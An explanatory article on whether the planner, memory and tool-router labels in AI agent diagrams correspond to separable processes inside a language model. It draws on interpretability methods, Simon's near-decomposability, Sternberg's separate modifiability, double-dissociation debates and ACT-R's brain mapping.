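# Do the planner, memory and tool router of an AI agent exist as separate processes inside its neural network?

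## What the labels name in an agent, and what the network contains

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over several steps. A language model's output determines the next step, and ordinary software carries it out. Engineers usually draw such a program as a set of boxes. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a typical set, with a large language model at the centre, a planning module that breaks the goal into ordered steps, tool use that connects the agent to outside programs and data, and memory that keeps information for the current task (short-term) or across sessions (long-term). Many drawings add a tool router, which selects the tool to use. Names like these are module labels, which designers give to the parts of an agent according to the job each part should do.

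The code and prompts around the language model make up the scaffold. In many agents the scaffold is minimal, and one neural network does most of the planning, remembering and tool selection. The diagram doesn't show whether that network contains a separate process for each of these or produces all three through the same intermixed computation. The answer matters to anyone who wants, for example, to monitor an agent's planning or fix its choice of tools without disturbing the rest.

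### One task, box by box

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, for a total of less than 900 euros, with "my usual seat". The agent has to look up the traveller's usual seat, split the request into flight, hotel and payment, choose a flight-search service from its tools, send the search, change the plan when the fare uses most of the budget, and record the booking for next time. In a typical diagram of an agent, memory looks up the seat and records the booking, the planner splits the request and changes the plan, and the tool router chooses the search service.

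*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a more exact vocabulary in a framework called CoALA, which describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing among those actions. The framework's parts come from cognitive architectures, an older family of programs that imitate human thought with explicit rules and separate memory stores. CoALA is modelled mainly on one of these programs, Soar. Psychologists later tried to match the modules of another, ACT-R, to brain regions.

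There are four kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever is active in the current round of decision-making, which here means the dates, the 900-euro limit and the list of flights just found. It is a data structure that persists between calls to the model. The scaffold builds each prompt from part of it and sorts the model's answer back into it. Episodic memory stores experience from earlier rounds, such as last year's booking with its aisle seat. Semantic memory stores facts about the world and about the agent itself, such as an employer's travel rules. Procedural memory stores how to do things, both as explicit procedures in the agent's code and as implicit knowledge in the language model's weights (the billions of numbers that training has set).

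Actions are external or internal. External actions, which CoALA also calls grounding, affect something outside the agent, such as a search request, a payment or a question to the traveller. Internal actions work on the agent's memories. Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to generate new information from what is in working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In the planning stage of each round, the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to propose actions, evaluate them and select one. The agent then executes that action, the environment returns an observation, and the next round starts.

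| Step in the booking | Usual label | CoALA's term | What does the work in a simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up last year's seat | Memory | Retrieval from episodic memory | A database query |
| Split the request into flight, hotel and payment | Planner | Reasoning, within planning | A call to the model with a planning prompt |
| Pick the flight-search service | Tool router | Selection of an external action | The model, as it writes the tool's name |
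| Send the search | Tool use | Execution | Scaffold code |
| See that the fare leaves too little for the hotel, and look at other dates | Planner | Evaluation and a new proposal | The model, in the call that takes in the search results |
| Save the booking | Memory | Learning | A write to the database |

CoALA has no separate component for the tool router. In its scheme, choosing a tool is the last step in a round of planning, so the labels "planner" and "tool router" refer to the same stage. The model's weights are one of the two forms of procedural memory, and those same weights do the reasoning, evaluating and selecting. One part of "memory" therefore contains the machinery for most of the other components.

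Engineers also don't claim that the boxes are cleanly separate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) organise their long survey, *Toward Efficient Agents*, around memory, tool use and planning, but call these categories "analytical rather than mutually exclusive". Memory can store reusable plans, planning includes deciding when to consult memory, and the results of tool calls become new memories. This overlap does no harm when the categories are used to sort papers, but it becomes a problem when someone assumes they name three things to look for in a network.

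### Three places where a label can be true

The right-hand column of the table mixes components outside the model, separate calls to the model, and computations inside a single run of the network.

With outside components there is little to argue about. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, define agent memory as a repository outside the model, and their notation makes the separation plain:

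$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$, the language model with frozen weights $\theta$. The model's inputs are a standing instruction $I$, the latest observation $o_t$ and the material $m_t$ that the scaffold has fetched from the repository $M$. An engineer can empty $M$, or swap in another traveller's bookings, without changing $\theta$. The label "memory" therefore describes $M$ literally, and reading the source code is enough to confirm this. A planner can be an outside component too. In LLM+P, a design from 2023, the language model only translates the problem into a formal planning language, and a conventional search program finds the plan. Researchers can remove such parts and rerun the agent to see what each one contributes.

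The formula also shows that the retrieved text enters the network only as input. The computation that picks the word "aisle" out of a page of old bookings and copies it into the seat field of a new one happens inside $\pi_\theta$. So although a database can be a real memory, how the network uses it may remain as obscure as anything else in the model.

Many scaffolds instead make a separate call to the same model for each job. One call prompts the model for a plan, another gives it a list of tools to choose from, and the same weights process both. Sumers and colleagues ask whether a method with one prompt for proposing actions and another for evaluating them is one agent or two. They answer that prompts that depend on each other belong to one agent, while steps that are useful on their own may count as several. They add that practitioners may choose whichever framing suits them if they use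 it consistently. This rule is sensible for drawing diagrams, but it doesn't settle what the planning prompt changes inside the network. The prompts are certainly distinct, but the planning prompt may activate parts of the network that are inactive under the tool prompt, or nearly all the same parts may process different text each time.

The remaining place to look is a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to next word. When the model writes the name of the flight-search service, it may be choosing the tool, recalling the budget and to some extent anticipating the hotel booking, all in the same run. No code separates these processes, and no log records them individually. If the model first writes "1. find flights, 2. find hotels", people can read that plan and later steps can use it. But forward passes produced the plan, and further forward passes turn it into actions, so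 the processes behind both are still hidden.

Whether a label names a distinct process is therefore an open question only for separate calls and for single forward passes. Authors use the word "memory" for all of these places, so judging a claim about "the agent's memory" requires knowing which place it concerns. Yang and colleagues separate three kinds of memory, and a fact about one need not hold for the others. Textual memory is text that people can read. Latent memory keeps experience in the network's activations (the temporary numbers that a run produces). Parametric memory encodes experience in the parameters of a dedicated memory module.

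### McDermott's warning

The problem with such names predates language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized the habit of naming a piece of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", and his examples were programs and data structures with names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. He suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. McDermott admits to making the three mistakes his paper ridicules, according to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence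 Meets Natural Stupidity*. Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for one of the fallacies in her essay *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

The remedy carries over to agents almost unchanged. If an engineer renames the planner G0034, the model still receives the prompt "make a plan" and returns a list of steps, but the name no longer suggests that something inside the network corresponds to the planner. That claim would now need evidence. The problem is worse for agents in one respect, because nobody wrote the computation that produces a language model's plan, whereas McDermott's researcher had written the loop called UNDERSTAND and could read it line by line.

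### What a transformer contains

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is a technical introduction to the methods for studying how they work internally. There are only a few basic terms.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands of entries long in a large model. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something from it and adds the result. The running vector that each layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a typical layer does this at position $i$:

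$$h_i = x_i + \sum_k \mathrm{head}_k(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i' = h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $x_i'$ is the stream as it leaves. The attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. In the travel example, a head could bring the figure 900 from the start of the conversation to the point where the model is comparing fares. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the strength of the response. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the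 text and runs the network again. A model call that generates a hundred tokens therefore takes about a hundred forward passes.

None of these parts is assigned a function in advance. Training adjusts the weights of every head and neuron to improve the output as a whole, and all of them write into the same stream, so a single vector can hold information about the budget, the plan and the tools. Researchers who look for meaningful units in a network therefore mostly use two other concepts, features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents something a person can name, such as "this text is about travel". Features need not line up with neurons. A network can store more features than its vectors have entries if the directions overlap a little, which is one reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of connected components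 that together account for a behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, in a later layer, uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

That circuit does something that could be called remembering, but it is far smaller than what any agent diagram labels "memory". If a planner or a tool router exists inside the network, it must be made of parts such as heads, neurons, directions in the stream, and the connections among them. It may involve many of these parts, and the same parts may also serve other purposes.

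### From scaffold code to trained weights

In the first few years of language-model agents, much of what the labels named was in the scaffold. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe how this has been changing. They call the older agents pipeline-based and write their action as $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$, where $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is handwritten logic that steers and constrains what the model's own policy, $\pi_\theta$, produces. In the newer agents, which they call model-native, training has put the abilities that the labels name into the weights, and the agent's policy is the model's policy, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$.

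Planning, tool use and memory have each moved at least partly from external software into the model. Planning began with external search programs such as the one in LLM+P, then relied on prompts that led the model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 later learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Tool use began as single structured requests. Prompting frameworks such as ReAct then imposed a loop of thought, action and observation, and OpenAI's o3 learned when and how to call tools as part of its training. The change is least clear-cut for memory. Models trained on very long inputs have partly replaced summaries and database lookups. MemAct trains the model to manage its own context, and MemoryLLM keeps a set of memory vectors that the network updates as it runs.

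The move is incomplete. Sang and colleagues say that pipeline and model-native memory often coexist in real systems. They also quote an industry view of working agents as "90% engineering, 10% intelligence", though their source is a LinkedIn post. The memory surveys of 2026 still list dozens of methods that store text outside the model. Some systems are again trained as separate parts. In AI-SearchPlanner, a small trainable model decides what to search for and in what order, while a large frozen model answers the question. "Planner" there names a distinct set of weights, so the label is as literal as one applied to a database.

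The question is harder to answer when a single model takes over the work of a pipeline, most obviously because the steps are no longer separate events. In a pipeline, an investigator can record, alter or replace the planning call and the tool call individually. When a model reasons, calls a tool and revises its plan in one continuous stretch of output, any division has to come from analyzing its activations.

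The training objective gives no help either. In the form that Sang and colleagues give, reinforcement learning looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward of a whole trajectory $\tau$, meaning the full sequence of reasoning and actions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

No term in this expression refers to a planner or a memory. A network with three separate modules gets the same score as a network with none if both book the same trips. Some methods reward individual steps, but a step is also behaviour, so rewarding it does not determine which parts of the network produce it.

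The labels also overlap. Sang and colleagues split tool use into planning and execution, but this "planning" covers the timing and order of tool calls and differs from the task planning in their previous chapter. MemAct treats memory management as a tool that the model calls, so the same output counts as both a memory operation and a choice of tool. A researcher looking for the tool router in such a model must first decide whether it includes decisions about memory.

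The equation $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$ means that no outside code intervenes in the agent's policy, which is its mapping from situations to actions. Sang and colleagues call this policy monolithic, but the equation does not settle whether the network computes it with well-separated parts or thoroughly mixed ones.

At the end of their 2023 paper, Sumers and colleagues imagine a future model that simulates memory, grounding, learning and decision-making explicitly in a very long context, and a still later one that does all of this "in neurons", with no written intermediate steps. They thought both unlikely in the immediate future, but suggest that even in the second case, CoALA could help researchers find and interpret the circuits involved. CoALA is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but its categories come from theories of human memory and from programs that people designed,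 and training a network on outcomes does not push it to divide the work in the same way.

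## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The claim that the travel agent's language model has a planner inside it can't fail as stated. If removing one group of neurons leaves the agent's plans intact, the planner may be somewhere else, and if every removal disturbs everything, researchers may not have found the right neurons yet. Research on the human mind has the same problem. The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, argued that experiments can show that a process has separate parts but can't show that it doesn't, because someone may later find a manipulation that separates them. Repeated failures to separate the proposed parts should still make researchers doubt that they have divided the process correctly.

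To make the claim falsifiable, a researcher has to name particular parts of the network and state in advance which behaviour altering those parts should change, and which should stay the same.

### Five grades of correspondence

A module label can correspond to an internal process more or less closely. The table lists five grades of correspondence, from weak to strong, using the planner as an example.

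| Grade | What it means for "planner" | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable | The network's activations contain the plan | On new requests, the activations predict the later steps no better than the words of the prompt do |
| 2. Causal | Altering the supposed planner changes the plan | The plan stays the same, although the alteration is strong enough to change something else |
| 3. Selective | Altering it changes the plan and almost nothing else | Recall, tool choice or ordinary writing get worse as well |
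| 4. One-to-one | The label matches only this process, and this process matches only the label | Another part of the network also makes plans, or this part also does the work of another label |
| 5. General | The correspondence holds across tasks, prompts and models | The same test fails with new wording, another kind of task or another model |

Researchers test the readable grade with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of a network's activations. If a probe can predict, before the model has written anything, that the hotel search will follow the flight search, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it.

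The causal grade requires an intervention, such as ablation, which removes or overwrites part of the network, or activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. Either can show that a part matters to planning, but a part that the model needs for every word it writes would also pass this test. The selective grade excludes such parts. A process meets it, and is therefore separable, if a researcher can alter the process while other functions stay nearly unchanged.

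A separable process can still fail the one-to-one grade. If the network chooses tools as part of planning, as in CoALA, a researcher might separate planning from memory and then find that the heads and neurons that plan also choose the tools, so "planner" and "tool router" would name the same process.

How strongly a component such as the planner must correspond to part of the network depends on the use. A person monitoring an agent's plans may need only a probe that reads them reliably in the situations that matter. An engineer who wants to repair the agent's choice of tools without disturbing anything else needs a part of the network that affects only that choice.

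### Simon, Fodor and Sternberg on what a part is

Parts of a system can be real without being fully independent. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Thick walls divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, it is almost even within each room but may still differ a good deal between rooms. After several days, it is nearly even throughout the building.

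Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference between them. This rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room and small for cubicles on opposite sides of a room wall. It is zero for cubicles with no wall in common. Simon calls the system nearly decomposable if, for some small number $\varepsilon$,

$$r_{ij} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in different rooms.}$$

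Each room then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature of the whole building.

In a network, the cubicles correspond to heads and neurons, and the heat flow corresponds to the effect that altering one component has on another. A planner would be a room, a group of components that affect each other strongly and the rest weakly. The number $\varepsilon$ makes "almost nothing else" in the selective grade precise, because the researcher has to state how much leakage still counts as separation. Simon notes that very few possible systems are nearly decomposable, and that fewer qualify as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

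All the layers share the residual stream, which complicates the comparison. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other parts of the economy, and he had to modify his definition to allow for it. The length of the test also matters, because damage to an agent's memory may leave its next planning step intact but ruin the plan twenty steps later, once the agent has lost track of the budget.

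Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because complex things form faster out of stable smaller ones. He compared two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable groups of ten, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, the second takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. This argument gives little reason to expect modules in a language model, because training doesn't assemble the network from parts. Sternberg cites simulations suggesting that specialised sub-networks can develop during learning if training favours short connections, but ordinary transformer training does not favour them.

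Philosophers often use "module" in a narrower sense. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) distinguished the general claim that the mind has faculties from his own modularity thesis, and listed properties that a modular system is likely to have. The best known is encapsulation: a module uses its own restricted information and can't access everything else the mind knows. He expected such modules mainly in perception and language, and doubted that general reasoning was modular. A planner is unlikely to be a module in this sense, since a good travel plan may draw on any information the agent has. This doesn't count against any of the five grades, because a researcher can still alter a process separately even if it takes in information from everywhere.

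Sternberg's criterion is closer to what an ablation can test. He defines two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that it is possible to change each without changing the other. Nobody can observe A and B directly, so an experimenter needs a measure of each, $M_A$ and $M_B$, and two manipulations, $F$ and $G$. The evidence then consists of four results:

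1. $F$ changes $M_A$.
2. $F$ leaves $M_B$ unchanged.
3. $G$ changes $M_B$.
4. $G$ leaves $M_A$ unchanged.

In the travel agent, $F$ could be the ablation of a supposed planner and $G$ the ablation of a supposed memory, with their effects measured by scores on planning and memory questions. The first two results are not enough, because the memory questions may be so easy that no ablation would lower the memory score. The third result shows that this score can fall. The fourth shows that memory can change while planning stays the same, which the other three results do not establish.

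One process often works on the output of another. A planner that receives the wrong budget from memory will produce a bad plan even if the planner works correctly. Sternberg advises measuring how a process operates rather than the quality of the material it receives. Here that means scoring the plan against the budget the model used, whether or not that budget was correct.

### A worked example with invented numbers

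Neuropsychologists call Sternberg's four results a double dissociation when the two measures are scores on different tasks. Damage to A harms task 1 but not task 2, while damage to B harms task 2 but not task 1. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a well-known pair of patients. After brain surgery, HM could repeat a string of digits normally but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF could learn new material normally but had trouble repeating even two digits. KF's case was strong evidence against the dominant theory of the time, which held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory.

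Suppose a researcher gives the travel model one test on putting the steps of a trip in order and another on recalling details from earlier in the conversation. The intact model answers 90% of the questions correctly on both. The researcher ablates a group of attention heads that supposedly form the planner, restores them, and then ablates another group that supposedly form the memory. The table shows four possible outcomes as drops in accuracy, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

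| What the result suggests | Part ablated | Drop on planning test | Drop on memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes | Supposed planner | 40 | 2 |
| | Supposed memory | 3 | 38 |
| One shared process | Supposed planner | 35 | 33 |
| | Supposed memory | 34 | 36 |
| Planning is merely harder | Supposed planner | 40 | 8 |
| | Supposed memory | 45 | 10 |
| One process, damaged to different degrees | Supposed planner | 30 | 10 |
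| | Supposed memory | 50 | 70 |

In the first outcome, each ablation harms performance on its own test and barely affects the other. In the second, both ablations harm performance on both tests, which refutes the claim that these particular heads form separate processes. Ablations that were too broad could also produce this result by damaging two separate processes at once. Davies notes that brain injuries often damage two processes together when they occupy neighbouring tissue, which is why neuropsychologists give less weight to impairments that occur together.

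In the third outcome, planning suffers more whichever part the researcher removes. Someone who ran only the first ablation would see drops of 40 and 8 and might conclude that they had found a planner. Davies takes an example of this mistake from the psychologist Tim Shallice. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, we don't need two reading systems to explain the difference, because rare words are harder.

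The fourth outcome is the easiest to misread, because each ablation harms its intended test more than the other test. Shallice showed in 1988 that a single process can produce this pattern, and called such effects resource artefacts. Suppose both tests depend on one resource. Planning accuracy falls steadily as the resource shrinks, while memory accuracy holds up under modest damage and then collapses. If the damage is modest in the first ablation and severe in the second, the result is the fourth outcome.

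The remedy is to compare the numbers within each column as well as within each row. Write $D(P, \text{plan})$ for the drop on the planning test after ablating the supposed planner, and use $M$ for the supposed memory. The crossover that Shallice requires is

$$D(P, \text{plan}) > D(M, \text{plan}) \quad \text{and} \quad D(M, \text{mem}) > D(P, \text{mem}).$$

If losing more of a resource never improves a score, a single resource can't produce both inequalities, because whichever ablation leaves less of it must do at least as much harm on both tests. The first outcome passes, since 40 is more than 3 and 38 is more than 2. The fourth fails, because ablating the supposed memory damages planning more (50) than ablating the supposed planner does (30). Comparisons within a column use the same test, so a difference in difficulty between the tests doesn't affect them.

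Sternberg warns against concluding that nothing changed merely because the data are too imprecise to show a change. With 200 questions per test, and treating the two runs as independent samples, the 95% interval around the 2-point drop in the first outcome runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 8. With 5,000 questions, it runs from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of about 3. Sternberg suggests fixing beforehand the largest difference that will count as no change, as drug researchers do to show that two drugs are equivalent. If the researcher sets that limit at 5 points, only the larger test supports the claim that memory survived the ablation.

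### Double dissociations without separate modules

Even a genuine crossover can wrongly suggest separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a neural network that mapped written words to their meanings. Its feedforward connections produced a first approximation of the meaning, and its recurrent connections, which loop back, refined it. According to Davies, removing 20% of the feedforward connections from the written input severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

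Every connection took part in processing both abstract and concrete words, so the network did not have a separate module for each kind. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so during training the network developed a stronger clean-up process for them and came to rely on it more. The double dissociation was evidence of a real division between two sets of connections, one for approximation and one for refinement, but the labels "abstract" and "concrete" described that division wrongly. An ablation study of an agent could mislabel a real division in the same way. A crossover between planning and memory questions might reflect, for example, a division between parts that handle long texts and parts that handle short ones.

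A double dissociation can appear even where there are no separate modules. Shallice pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, yet nobody would call neighbouring patches of the visual field separate modules. Chance can also produce the pattern. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of the bell curve describing its performance. This is a serious risk in language models, where a researcher can try thousands of ablations and report the two most striking. Testing the chosen pair on new questions and comparing it with random ablations of the same size helps guard against this.

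According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone object in *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001) that researchers who look for dissociations already assume that the mind is modular. They argue that theorists have no fixed criteria for a pure case, so when a patient fits a theory badly, they can keep looking for a purer case indefinitely. A researcher who ablates a network can do the same by trimming a group of attention heads until the damage looks selective and then treating the result as a discovery. The claim then has no chance to fail, because the researcher assumed from the start that a selective group exists.

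### Lesions in a chip whose modules are known

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) applies lesion studies to a simple electrical system that engineers already understand, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules of a modular system.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a much more complex device, the MOS 6502 chip from the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Engineers know its modules exactly. Registers hold small amounts of data, a decoder interprets instructions, and an arithmetic unit does sums. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, disabled them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

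Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games. Some were necessary for just one, so a researcher who followed the usual reasoning might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor is part of something simple, such as an adder, that any program might use. A transistor necessary for just one game meets the selective grade if the test includes only these three games. It would probably fail the general grade, since Jonas and Kording expect the finding wouldn't carry over to other games.

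The study also shows that the readable grade establishes little. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of them was directly related to it. They suspect that the activity and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

Part of the trouble was the choice of tasks. A whole game uses nearly everything on the chip, and Jonas and Kording accept that lesions would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Disabling a whole component, such as the graphics chip, might also have separated functions roughly, although they deny that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it. Researchers who study language models can avoid both limitations by writing thousands of short prompts that each require one operation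 and by ablating groups of components together. But planning a trip is more like playing a game than adding two numbers, so a test at that level may find components that trip planning depends on but that aren't specific to planning, just as the lesions found transistors that only Donkey Kong depended on but that weren't specific to that game's function.

### The defenders' replies

Davies's main reply is that the critics attack a rule hardly anyone follows, that a double dissociation logically proves that separate modules exist. Plaut's network refutes that rule. In Davies's account, neuropsychologists look for the best explanation of all the evidence, as other scientists do, and a double dissociation makes some explanations more likely than others. The cases of HM and KF changed the theory of memory in this way without proving the new theory. Chater, one of the critics, comes close to this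 position when he writes that each proposed link between an impairment and a structure "must be considered on its merits", but he rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering structure.

*How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a 2011 comment on Sternberg's work, grants that Sternberg shows which data a modular system should produce, but notes that experimenters usually want to do the reverse and infer the number of modules from data. The kinds of data that are most useful for the first purpose may not be the most useful for the second.

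Researchers also disagree about how often a network without modules produces a double dissociation. Sternberg mentions an argument that this happens only in relatively small networks. Language models are far larger, but the argument concerned older kinds of network, so it is weak evidence about transformers.

Neuropsychologists have to assume that a brain doesn't reorganise itself after an injury, and that all healthy people have the same basic mental structure. Both assumptions are easier to satisfy in a language model. A network with frozen weights can't relearn after an ablation, though its later layers may respond differently to the altered residual stream. Researchers can also make both ablations in one network, so the comparison doesn't depend on two patients having been alike before their injuries. They need to assume a shared structure only when they extend the result to other models.

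Sternberg's own answer is to study the parts of a single task instead of comparing tasks. His example is an experiment on sleep loss by Sanders and colleagues, in which people had to respond to a clear or degraded stimulus, using a familiar or an unfamiliar response. Sleep loss slowed them by 17 milliseconds when the stimulus was clear and by 98 when it was degraded, but an unfamiliar response added the same amount of time whether or not they had slept. Sternberg concludes that sleep loss affects the identification of the stimulus but not the selection of a response. Some researchers who compared tasks had concluded that sleep loss affects all thinking, because it harms performance on so many of them. It may do so because every task involves some perception. Every test of a language model likewise requires it to process a prompt, so an ablation that disrupts this processing can look like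 damage to everything.

The same approach could work on a booking that succeeds only if the model both orders the steps correctly and recalls the right seat. If these two successes are independent, the chance of a correct booking is their product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{recall}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a longer trip lowers $p_{\text{plan}}$ from 0.90 to 0.60, and that placing more text between the seat preference and the booking lowers $p_{\text{recall}}$ from 0.95 to 0.76. When the preference is recent, the success rate falls from 0.855 for the short trip to 0.570 for the long one. When the preference is far back in the text, it falls from 0.684 to 0.456. The longer trip cuts success to two thirds in both cases, which is the expected result if trip length affects only planning and the extra text affects only recall. A rate of 0.30 for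 the long trip with the distant preference would mean either that the two changes affect a common process or that the two successes weren't independent to begin with.

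## The precedent from brain science: matching ACT-R's modules to brain regions

Researchers can't ablate parts of a healthy person's brain, so psychologists have relied mostly on brain scans to look for the modules of a cognitive architecture. The leading example is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational). Psychologists have developed it since the 1970s from evidence about people's behaviour, and since 2003 they have also used its models to predict activity in particular brain regions.

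### How an ACT-R model divides a task

ACT-R describes the mind as a set of modules that each do one kind of work. Visual and aural modules take in information, and manual and vocal modules act on the world. The declarative memory module retrieves facts such as "3 + 4 = 7". The problem state module, also called the imaginal module, holds an intermediate result, such as 3x = 12 on the way to solving 3x − 10 = 2. The goal module keeps track of what the person intends to do, and the procedural module chooses each next step, but no module is called a planner.

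The modules exchange information through buffers. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* explains that each module has one or more buffers, and each buffer holds only one item. The procedural module is the central production system. It contains if-then rules, called production rules, and compares their conditions with the contents of the buffers. For example, if the visual buffer holds an equation, a rule can fire and start a search of declarative memory for an arithmetic fact. Modules can work in parallel, but each does only one thing at a time.

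To model a task, a researcher writes the rules and facts it requires. Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010), in *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, modelled people doing column subtraction. When the upper digit is 3 and the lower digit is 6, their model goes through these steps:

1. The visual module reads the two digits.
2. Declarative memory retrieves 3 − 6 = −3, which is negative, so the model has to borrow.
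3. The model adds 10 to the upper digit, and declarative memory retrieves 13 − 6 = 7.
4. The problem state module records that a borrowing is in progress, which takes about 200 milliseconds.
5. The manual module clicks on 7.

Running the model produces a timeline of when each module starts and stops. Brain scans offer a further check on this timeline. Response times and errors alone can't confirm it, because a model with different intermediate steps could give the same answers at the same times.

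### From a timeline to a predicted signal

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, known as the BOLD response, which follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. To predict this response, ACT-R researchers assign each module a small region of the brain and assume that the region becomes active whenever the module does. They write the timeline of a module as a demand function $D(t)$, which is 1 while the module is working and 0 otherwise. A gamma-shaped function $H(t)$ describes the response to a brief burst of activity, and adding up the responses to all the bursts gives the predicted signal $B(t)$:

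$$H(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{a} e^{-t/s}, \qquad B(t) = \int_0^t D(x)\,H(t-x)\,dx$$

Here $m$ sets the height of the curve, $s$ its time scale and $a$ its shape. Borst and colleagues used ACT-R's default values, $s = 0.75$ seconds and $a = 6$, which put the peak at $a \times s = 4.5$ seconds. They left $m$ at 1, so their model predicted the shape of each signal but not its size.

Suppose the problem state module makes one brief update at 0 seconds and another at 4 seconds. The table shows the predicted signal at each scan. Scans are two seconds apart, and the signal is scaled so that the response to a single update peaks at 1.

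| Seconds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the update at 0 s | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Response to the update at 4 s | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Predicted signal | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

The two responses overlap, so the signal peaks higher and lasts longer than it would after one update. The area under the whole curve depends only on how long the module works in total. Ten mouse clicks therefore produce the same area whether they come quickly or slowly, but slow clicks produce a lower and broader curve. A harder task that slows people down should thus lower the peak in the brain's hand area, whereas we would expect a higher peak if difficulty raised activity everywhere.

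The regions in the 2010 study came from earlier ACT-R work. Researchers had chosen them from the literature, then adjusted them slightly after trying new tasks.

| Module | Region in the left hemisphere | Centre (x, y, z in mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem state | Intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe | −24, −67, 44 |
| Declarative memory | Inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the prefrontal cortex | −43, 24, 25 |
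| Manual | Precentral gyrus, in the motor cortex | −42, −23, 54 |
| Visual | Fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain | −43, −60, −16 |
| Aural | Secondary auditory cortex | −48, −21, 7 |

Each region is a box about 15 millimetres wide. *A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008) also places the goal module in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the procedural module in the caudate nucleus, deep inside the brain. Its first author, John Anderson, is the psychologist who created ACT-R.

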